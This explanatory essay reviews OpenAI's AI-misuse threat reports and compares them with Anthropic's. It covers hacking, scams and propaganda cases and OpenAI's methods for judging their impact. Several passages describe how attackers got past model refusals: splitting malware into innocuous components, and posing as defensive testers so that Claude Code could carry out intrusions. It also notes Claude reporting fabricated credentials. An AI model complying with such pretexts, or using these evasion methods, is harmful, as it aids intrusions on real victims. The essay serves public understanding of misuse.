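# What the OpenAI threat reports by Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman concluded about AI misuse

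## What the reports are and how they judge harm

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published threat reports on the misuse of its AI models since February 2024. In a threat report, a company describes the misuse it found on its own service and what it did about it. Social media platforms and security firms had published such reports for years before that. The people, groups or state bodies behind the misuse are called threat actors. OpenAI's reports deal mostly with hacking, scams and covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics that hide who is behind them. Outsiders cannot see what users type into ChatGPT, so these reports are the main public record of malicious activity there.

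Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman wrote the October 2024 report, the first to bring the best-known findings together. According to the security news site CyberScoop, Nimmo was then a principal investigator at OpenAI and Flossman a member of its technical staff. Nimmo had developed his scale for grading propaganda campaigns, the subject of Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020), while he was director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that maps online networks. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) offered a model for dividing an online operation into phases so that investigators could catch it sooner and share what they knew.

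### The series

The first report, a February 2024 post that OpenAI prepared with Microsoft, covered hackers working for states. The next, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published on 30 May, covered five propaganda operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by a commercial company in Israel. It has no byline, but Nimmo presented its findings in Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024), stressing that all five operations used AI but none used it exclusively.

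OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the October report, covers both hacking and propaganda. Three of its eleven case studies are about hackers, and the other eight range from political networks to a gambling spammer and a hoax. Its last page names Nimmo and Flossman as authors. OpenAI's announcement of 9 October, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), put the company's running total for the year at more than 20 operations and deceptive networks.

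The range widened in February 2025 with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). Its eight cases include a surveillance tool that its promoters said fed reports to the Chinese security services, applicants who used false identities to get remote jobs, and two scams that apparently ran from Cambodia. Nimmo wrote it with Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley. The June report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), has ten cases, four of which probably originated in China. Nimmo wrote that one with Zhang, Sophia Farquhar, Max Murphy and Kimo Bumanglag.

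Flossman is not named on either of those reports. He is named again, with Nimmo, Bumanglag, Hartley, Zhang, Lotus Ruan and Jack Stubbs, on OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October under the same main title as June's report. The October report covers three hacking operations, a group of scam networks, users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, and two influence operations. By then the total since February 2024 had reached "over 40 networks". The series continued in February 2026 with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

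Attributing the conclusions of the whole series to Nimmo and Flossman is a little loose, because only the October 2024 report is theirs alone. In it, they found that AI had given hackers no breakthrough and propagandists no large audience. They also argued that AI companies can see things other companies miss, although the phrase later used for this, "unique vantage point", comes from the February 2025 report, which Flossman did not sign. A team of seven wrote the October 2025 report.

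The totals count only the networks that OpenAI found, acted on and chose to write about, and Nimmo and Flossman called their own eleven cases a sample.

### How OpenAI builds a case

OpenAI's investigations often start with a lead from outside the company. Of the eleven cases in the October 2024 report, OpenAI's own investigators found four. Public reporting or outside research, including work by Meta, Microsoft and Clemson University, pointed them to another four. The remaining three, which were the report's only hacking cases, came from tips. A scam investigation in the June 2025 report began when the scammers happened to text a fraudulent job offer to an OpenAI investigator, which is why it was named "Wrong Number".

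The investigators start with one account and look for others connected to it. Some accounts share technical infrastructure. When SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese hacking group, sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees, OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it too. Other accounts are linked by habits, such as the language of their prompts or activity that keeps to office hours in mainland China. For propaganda, the investigators also search the open internet for text the model produced, which leads them to the fake personas posting it. When they can't find the text, they usually note in the report that it is unknown whether it was ever published.

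Most single prompts would not prove misuse, because anyone might ask for a letter to be translated or code to be fixed. In October 2025 OpenAI said a "meaningful share" of threat activity fell into this grey zone. The company therefore judges patterns of behaviour across an account or a network. Its analysts use ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise what the suspects typed. Nimmo and Flossman reported that such tools had cut some steps from days to minutes, though people still had to use their judgement throughout.

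OpenAI then bans the accounts and shares what it has learned. Much of this consists of indicators, which are technical traces, such as a web domain, that let others recognise the same operation. Recipients can include upstream providers, whose email, internet access or hosting an operation uses before it turns to AI; downstream providers, such as social media platforms, where the finished product appears; and government authorities.

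The write-up follows a fixed order of actor, behaviour and completions. This adapts the ABC framework (actor, behaviour, content), which investigators of online propaganda commonly use to describe a campaign. Nimmo and Flossman replaced "content" with "completions", the word for what a model returns in response to a prompt. The actor section covers who was probably responsible, the behaviour section covers how the operation worked, and the completions section covers what the actor asked the model to produce.

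For hacking cases, the reports generally add a table that sorts the requests by type. Microsoft proposed the categories in February 2024 as an extension of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. For example, a request for the default password of an industrial router counts as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Most cases then end with a verdict on impact, and OpenAI uses different tests for hacking and propaganda.

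### The test for hacking

For hacking, OpenAI asks whether the model gave the attacker a novel capability, meaning one the attacker could not have got from other public sources or tools. Nimmo and Flossman applied this standard to SweetSpecter in October 2024, and their colleagues repeated it almost word for word in June and October 2025.

The investigators judge harm by comparing what an attacker did with a chatbot to what the attacker could have done with a search engine, published manuals and free hacking software. The comparison is easy for a request such as a router password. That request came from CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reporting ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and OpenAI classed much of the group's activity as looking up things that an attacker would once have found through a search engine. Debugging is a less obvious case, since a search engine will not fix somebody's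 code. The claim there has to be that the attacker could have reached the same result by other means, perhaps more slowly. The investigators make these judgments by reading what the actors asked for and received. The reports describe no trial in which similar attackers work with and without the model.

An attacker can therefore get quite a lot of help from AI even when OpenAI finds "no novel capability". Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that one Chinese-language phishing group had probably made such gains, including fewer language errors and faster routine coding, but it found no novel capability.

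Nimmo and Flossman also wrote that their finding agreed with OpenAI's assessment of its model GPT-4o under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. That assessment had found no material advance in exploiting real software flaws.

### The test for propaganda

The reports assess influence operations with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Researchers who expose a propaganda campaign seldom know what it was meant to achieve, and can hardly ever show that it changed anyone's mind. The scale therefore grades a campaign on things anyone can observe: how many platforms its material has reached, how many separate communities have taken it up, and who has amplified it.

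| Category | How far the operation has spread | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Fake accounts on X, most without a single follower, reply to allies of the late Alexei Navalny and get no answer |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | An Iranian network posts on websites, X and Instagram, and hardly anyone shares the material |
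| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A hoaxer fakes a ChatGPT error message to "expose" a Russian troll, and the joke travels from X to Reddit and LinkedIn |
| 4 | Out of social media and into the mainstream press | News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador publish anti-American articles that a Chinese operation produced with ChatGPT |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for president repeats the operation's story in a speech |
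| 6 | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | A government bans an import because of a planted rumour |

The first four illustrations are cases from OpenAI's reports. The last two are invented, because OpenAI rated no operation above Category 4 in the 2024 and 2025 reports described here.

An operation moves up the first five categories as its material spreads further, but a call for violence puts it in Category 6 however few people see it. The scale also records where material went but doesn't measure whether readers believed it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) accepts that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but finds it inadequate for some others.

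To assign a case to a category, the investigators look for authentic engagement, meaning views, likes, replies or shares from real people outside the operation. Raw counts can be misleading because they may include the operation's own activity. In a campaign around Ghana's 2024 presidential election, many Instagram posts drew 30 to 32 comments each, but the operators were having ChatGPT write comments in batches of 30. OpenAI estimated that most of those posts had no more than two genuine comments. OpenAI may also revise a category later. In October 2025 it lowered a Russian operation from Category 3 to Category 2 after French government investigators and independent researchers showed that the operation's supposed partnerships with British organisations were probably fictional.

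Neither test covers everything in the reports. There is no scale for scams, where the evidence of harm tends to be indirect, such as a chat in which the scammer and the target discuss a payment of thousands of dollars. OpenAI did not judge the impact of the job-application fraud or the surveillance tool of February 2025, and wrote that doing so would require information from other parties. The reports' broad conclusions about impact are based mainly on the hacking and propaganda cases.

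### The three conclusions

OpenAI's October 2024 report found that threat actors' experiments had not led to "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to create substantially new malware", and that the models offered them only "limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking that public tools without AI already provided.

Nimmo and Flossman wrote in the same report that they had seen no such breakthrough in these actors' ability to "build viral audiences" for propaganda.

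The February 2025 report argues that when threat actors use AI, they give AI companies "a unique vantage point into threat activity", if those companies can detect and investigate it.

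## Did the models give attackers new abilities?

The clearest evidence that AI gave hackers only incremental help comes from six cases, three in the October 2024 report and three in the October 2025 report. In each case, OpenAI's investigators could read what the hackers typed, and most of it was fairly ordinary.

### The case for "incremental"

SweetSpecter, the suspected Chinese group that emailed malware to OpenAI staff, mostly asked questions that a junior security tester might ask. Its operators asked about published flaws in common software, how internet-wide scanners work, and what themes would get government employees to open an attachment. They also asked for help finding ways into a prominent car manufacturer's infrastructure and debugging code that sent text messages. OpenAI judged that they could have got all of this from several public sources. The group's emails never reached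 the employees' work inboxes, which suggests that OpenAI's email filters worked but doesn't show whether its models helped the attackers.

CyberAv3ngers, a group reportedly tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was already known for attacking industrial equipment. It compromised equipment at a Pennsylvania water authority in November 2023, and its attack the next month disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. Its campaigns often relied on weak or factory-set passwords, well-documented flaws and free scanning tools. It asked ChatGPT for information suited to these methods, including lists of electricity companies and common industrial routers in Jordan. It also asked for help with small scripts and with disguising malicious code.

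STORM-0817, an Iranian group, came closest to building a tool with ChatGPT. It used ChatGPT to debug Android spyware that could collect contacts, call logs, location and files, and to write server software to receive the stolen data. It also worked on a tool to collect details of Instagram users' followers, and seems to have tested it on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. OpenAI called the spyware "relatively rudimentary" and again found that ChatGPT had given only limited, incremental help.

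A year later, when the models were better, OpenAI reached the same conclusion. In October 2025 it wrote that its models had "consistently refused outright malicious requests" from the three hacking groups in that report. The groups still got help by asking for components separately. A Russian-speaking operator with apparent links to criminal groups wanted malware for controlling other people's computers and stealing their passwords. When the model refused direct requests, the operator asked for pieces of code that each had some legitimate use, then probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of these prompts required deep knowledge of Windows. This supports OpenAI's conclusion, because the operator had to know which pieces to ask for and how they fitted together.

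The Korean-language accounts each worked on one narrow task, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign. The Chinese-language group, which OpenAI called "Phish and Scripts", targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. It used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and work on its malware. Its operators discussed details of encryption with the model but protected their traffic with a simple, fixed key. OpenAI took this as a sign that the team was competent but unsophisticated.

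OpenAI has a decent case that its models did not give attackers new abilities. These six groups asked for familiar things, and the results that investigators could see were mediocre. The refusals are weaker evidence, because a refusal does little to stop someone who can get the components of what they asked for one at a time.

### A second look at one group

The security firm Volexity had been tracking the Phish and Scripts group separately, under the name UTA0388, and published its own account in the same week as OpenAI. Between June and August 2025, it detected emails from invented researchers at invented institutions, which led targets to download malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, some messages mixed English, Mandarin and German, and some of the malware archives contained pornographic videos or Buddhist chants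 for no obvious reason. Volexity thought this incoherence suggested automation that didn't take context into account.

This fits OpenAI's picture of an unsophisticated team. It fits less well with OpenAI's view that the group gained mainly from better language, since an email partly in Mandarin is unlikely to persuade a target in Berlin.

The accounts also differ on how far the group had automated its work. OpenAI saw the operators researching whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, could pick targets and write to them automatically, but could not confirm that they had gone ahead. Volexity, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), concluded with medium confidence that automation, "LLM or otherwise", had in some cases created and sent the emails with little or no human oversight. The group sent up to 26 emails within three days, and Volexity counted five variants of its malware between April and September.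 Volexity had too little data to say whether using AI had succeeded, but it expected the volume of tailored emails to give the group many chances to break in, even if some emails were in the wrong language.

Volexity's findings are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion of "no novel capability", but they suggest that the more important change may have been in the number of attempted attacks, which OpenAI's test was not designed to measure.

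### What the test leaves out

"No novel capability" means that attackers could have done the same things without the models, but it doesn't cover the time the models save them. Suppose a piece of malware takes a week to write with manuals and an afternoon with a chatbot. The attacker has gained no new ability, but can now write far more malware in a month. OpenAI has acknowledged this kind of saving outside hacking. It wrote that A2Z, a propaganda network, would probably have needed a large team of people before AI.

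Whether a chatbot gives attackers a new ability also depends on their skill. It may well do so for someone who can't follow a public manual, even though an expert would learn nothing from it. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, studied traces that attackers had left behind. It found that novices could build malicious tools with AI, though the tools were limited and had limited success, while skilled users built "astonishing capabilities". Talos also found that most of these attackers could get the models to comply without sophisticated tricks, which is less reassuring than OpenAI's account of refusals.

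Scams are the clearest evidence that attackers can do serious harm without new abilities. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes "Date Bait", a fake dating agency that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts and create a logo. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers and automated replies continued the conversation. The men then had to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each man in the "kill", their term for the final payment.

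Every step of this is an old trick, and a criminal could hire someone with any technical skill it requires. Still, OpenAI thought the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. In a second case, "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit and offered to recover fraud victims' lost money. They most often asked ChatGPT for translation.

The figures are uncertain because OpenAI's main evidence in both cases was the scammers' own inputs. In Date Bait, these suggested that the scammers had hundreds of simultaneous targets and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The figures may be too high or too low, and scam workers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about the False Witness scam, which provides some outside support.

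OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This is a benefit, but a count of conversations cannot show whether more losses were prevented than caused.

Fake employment works in a similar way. OpenAI reported applicants with false identities in February 2025, and its June report opens with another scheme involving IT workers. An impostor who gets a remote job receives a salary and usually a login to the employer's systems, which is much of what a hacker wants, without needing malware.

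### When the model did the hacking

In the cases so far, people asked a chatbot for help and then carried out the attack themselves. In November 2025, weeks after OpenAI had repeated its conclusion, its competitor Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group instead used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software, to carry out attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

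Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. Several copies of Claude then mapped the target's network, found weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

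Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Most of the group's tools were free and widely available, and Anthropic wrote that the custom framework "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". OpenAI's test might therefore not distinguish an operation in which software did most of the spying from a request for a router's default password.

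Many security researchers were unconvinced. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether they had been victims too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic also corrected its post the day after publication. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but the correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

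Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. He agreed that the attack was not fully autonomous. People had built the framework, which he called the hardest part, and they reviewed Claude's findings before it moved to the next stage. But he thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

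Beaumont's point about familiar techniques does not really address Anthropic's main claim, which was about labour. Easterly's questions do, and Anthropic's public account leaves several of them unanswered. MITRE ATT&CK has since catalogued the campaign, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it is hard to count as separate confirmation. The 80 to 90% figure is best treated as the company's own estimate. The more modest claim, that a small team used a model to carry out much of a real intrusion, is easier to accept, partly because Klein was so open about what the people did.

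### How far the method spread

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found that the way of working it had described in November 2025 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals. Free software for running AI-led attacks now reproduces much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build by hand.

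This time Anthropic tried to measure uplift, which it described as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". In one case, a single French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access to AI models to attack European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform, then built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

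In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, did nearly all of the work.

Anthropic described these as its most notable cases, not typical ones, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are. It is also hard to know what the same people would have managed without Claude. Even so, "incremental" seems too weak a description of one person getting into 14 organisations.

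Anthropic wrote that no operation in the report depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI had made familiar attacks cheaper. Two of its cases are a little hard to reconcile with that. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had Claude search for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own lab.

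OpenAI asked whether attackers could have got the same help from public sources. For these flaws it seems they could not, because the flaws were undocumented. The type of attack is still old, since an expert might have found the flaws by hand. The people involved were not complete beginners. Two of the GTG-10007 operators were computing undergraduates, and one of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. That fits Talos's finding that AI helps most when people already have some knowledge.

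### OpenAI's changing view of its own models

OpenAI's assessments of its later models are very different from the one of GPT-4o that Nimmo and Flossman cited in October 2024.

One measure of a model's hacking ability is the capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 scored 27% on such challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to TechInformed, a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it could develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below that level but expected its models to reach it soon.

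OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) records the first launch that the company treated as High. OpenAI did this as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it had. GPT-5.4 Thinking later became the first general-purpose model with OpenAI's safeguards for that level.

OpenAI defines a model as reaching the next level, "Critical", if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. In its *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach Critical.

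A rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, not what criminals have done with it. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse when it released Astra, and Anthropic found that none of its 2026 hacking cases involved its most capable models. Real misuse may therefore lag behind the ratings.

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report adds little evidence on whether the models gave attackers new abilities. It has no case labelled as a hacking operation. The "cyber special operations" in one of its titles were Chinese propaganda and intimidation campaigns. The closest case to hacking involved a set of accounts, probably Chinese, that drafted suspicious emails to US state officials and policy analysts and asked about face-swapping software.

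### Wrong, or out of date?

OpenAI's conclusion that its models did not give attackers new abilities is mostly out of date. The October 2024 finding was a fair reading of the cases behind it, since the groups asked for basic help and the one piece of malware under development was crude. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o also supported it. The October 2025 finding fits the three groups it describes, and OpenAI limited it to its own models. But Anthropic had already detected GTG-1002 by then, so the finding was out of date as a guide to AI and hacking in general on the day it was published.

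Even in 2024, the finding of "no novel capability" did not mean that misuse caused little harm, though phrases like "limited, incremental capabilities" made it easy to read that way. By September 2026, the finding no longer held for OpenAI's strongest model, Astra, because OpenAI had concluded that the model could find flaws that nobody had published.

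## Did AI-assisted propaganda reach real people?

OpenAI's finding about propaganda has held up better than its finding about hacking, though exceptions have accumulated since 2025. OpenAI first stated it in May 2024, summarizing its report on five covert operations as "no significant audience increase due to our services". That statement and the later one about "viral audiences" both concern the audience that AI added. A propagandist who already had a large following could therefore use ChatGPT and keep that following without contradicting either statement, and one Russian network later did roughly that.

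### Nimmo's explanation

In a report carried by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Nimmo said that AI let operators produce more material and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, which was getting it in front of people "in a way that seems credible". He also warned that operations that fail for years can suddenly start reaching people if nobody is looking for them.

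A Rwandan network that OpenAI banned in July 2024 posted a lot, but its tweets spread very little. It used ChatGPT to write thousands of tweets supporting the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the governing party, before that year's election. Some of its accounts posted hundreds of times an hour. None of the tweets that investigators found got as many as ten replies, likes or shares, and many got none. The operators may have cared more about hashtags, since they repeated the same two or three throughout, and some of these reached the top ten trends in Rwanda. But the party's own account, which had over 300,000 followers, was promoting one of the same hashtags, so investigators couldn't tell how much the network had contributed.

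Three other networks posted about elections that year, including A2Z and the Iranian operation STORM-2035. OpenAI put all four in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which meant that their ability to reach real people remained limited. The low ratings partly reflect OpenAI's own intervention. OpenAI stopped an Israeli company's comments on the Indian election less than 24 hours after they began, so the campaign had little chance to find an audience. Its rating is therefore weak evidence of how many people it could have reached in a month.

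The case that reached the most people in the October 2024 report was a hoax about AI. In June 2024 an X account, probably run from the United States, posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credits while arguing for Donald Trump. Someone had apparently typed the message by hand, since its code was invalid and it got the model's name wrong. Strangers spread the hoax, which the Rwandan network could not get them to do with its own posts. The original post had only five reposts and three likes in one screenshot, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began asking OpenAI about it. OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category 3 and suggested that people liked the idea of an inept Russian troll.

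### Audiences that may not exist

Fake engagement made one rating especially hard to settle, that of "Sneer Review", a probable Chinese operation in OpenAI's June 2025 report.

The operators posted a TikTok video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw them generate 220 comments for the video in English and Urdu. TikTok displayed 199 comments under it. All of them could have come from the operation, and OpenAI concluded that most probably did.

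The likes were harder to judge than the comments, because investigators can match a comment to text that ChatGPT produced, but a like contains no text. Two of the operation's TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and tweets from its main X account typically got around 10,000 views. One suspicious sign was a Facebook copy of one of the network's TikTok videos, which had over 1,000 likes and 21 shares but no comments. OpenAI therefore placed the operation at the low end of Category 3 if the figures on X and TikTok were authentic, and lower if the likes and views were mostly fake too.

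The people running Sneer Review also had a reason to want big numbers, regardless of what the public thought. They used ChatGPT to write what looked like a performance review of the operation that listed timelines and the platforms they had targeted.

A similar problem arises with "High Five", an operation in the same report that OpenAI connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operation ran five TikTok channels promoting President Bongbong Marcos, each with 6,000 to 12,000 followers. The comments came from dozens of accounts with almost no friends. Views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million. On Facebook, the operators wanted to flood the comment sections under mainstream news reports. They generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN News post, which received about 23,000 in total.

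OpenAI rated High Five Category 2 and advised caution about the viewing figures. This is reasonable, but a million views could have come from real people or been bought, and OpenAI could not tell which from its side. The rating is better supported for the comments, none of which drew more than a handful of reactions.

In 2025, OpenAI moved the Russian operation "Stop News" down a category because its partnerships were probably fictional. A school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California had appeared to announce partnerships with it. According to VIGINUM, the French agency whose findings led to the new rating, the operators had exploited technical flaws in the organizations' websites to add the announcements themselves.

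By then the operators had started making videos in which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia's role in Africa. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) counted about 255,000 views on the newsreader's 50 YouTube videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media. The main X account had 172 followers.

### Getting into the news

Most operations still reached few real people. In June 2026 OpenAI again found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", this time for Chinese accounts that had joined American arguments about AI. The exceptions mostly involved articles in real news outlets.

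"Sponsored Discontent", the Chinese operation that OpenAI described in February 2025, got anti-American articles onto Latin American news sites and reached Category 4. A year later, OpenAI put two more operations at the low end of that category. One of them, "Trolling Stone", campaigned for Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader who was under arrest in Argentina. Its operators, some of them very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, used ChatGPT to write articles in Argentinian Spanish and then comments on those articles, apparently to imitate a grassroots campaign. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of the articles. OpenAI couldn't establish how the articles got onto those sites.

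The other operation, "No Bell", placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites, many of them by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Investigators found his byline on 53 articles but no trace of him in Norwegian research databases, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it.

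OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two more successful campaigns. In "Bogus Bylines", people using Iranian accounts invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with roughly a dozen small and medium outlets. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), NBC News found that Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, an American site, but this is little evidence that it fooled an editor, because it used a community section where anyone can post without review.

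The second campaign, "Dark Clark", has spread further than any other operation in the series. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. Its local staff apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who employed them.

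The operators also spread fakes, including an audio clip released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) lists the denial among several fact-checks and official denials that appeared to respond to the operation's material.

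The episode behind the high rating began in Peru. The operators said they had posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

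Some of this is known only from the operators' own claims. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with, and wrote that their claims "cannot be taken at face value". But the press coverage, the politician's reaction and the Bolivian denial are public, so it is hard to argue that the operation reached nobody.

### Was it the AI?

OpenAI's best evidence that AI text does not create an audience comes from "Fish Food", a set of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the follower count probably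 mattered more than whether AI had written the tweet.

The comparison is useful because the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time. But it covers only six tweets, and follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views, since the larger account had about 700 times as many followers but about 2,600 times as many views. It also includes no human-written tweets from the same accounts, so it doesn't measure what AI added. The comparison is still good evidence that AI text won't draw many views to an account with few followers, as Nimmo had argued in 2024.

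Dark Clark also fits his argument. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. They created some fakes with AI, including supposedly leaked documents, but NPR reported that this was a minority of the workload. Unwitting employees produced most of the center's original content. OpenAI compared the operation to a Russian one that posed as an independent news outlet, which Facebook and Twitter exposed in 2020.

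ChatGPT had a similarly limited role in the campaign that OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed in August 2026. Russian accounts were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts that would draw people to the institute's website, but not to write the website's content, which included copied and misattributed academic work.

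Bogus Bylines is much harder to explain this way. The Iranians used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft emails pitching them to editors. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been valuable to them "above and beyond just being a shortcut". It gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier.

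This is one expert's judgement of one case, and nobody has compared the articles with what the same people could have written unaided. If he is right, though, Nimmo's distinction between producing material and distributing it doesn't apply to articles. Good English helps persuade an editor to accept an article, which then reaches the site's existing readers, whereas a tweet needs followers however well it is written.

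Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI rated the Iranian campaign's articles Category 4 and its mass-produced social media comments Category 2. The same operators used the same tool for both. OpenAI's 2024 finding still looks right for networks of fake accounts, but no longer for articles that pass through an editor.

### Reach is not persuasion

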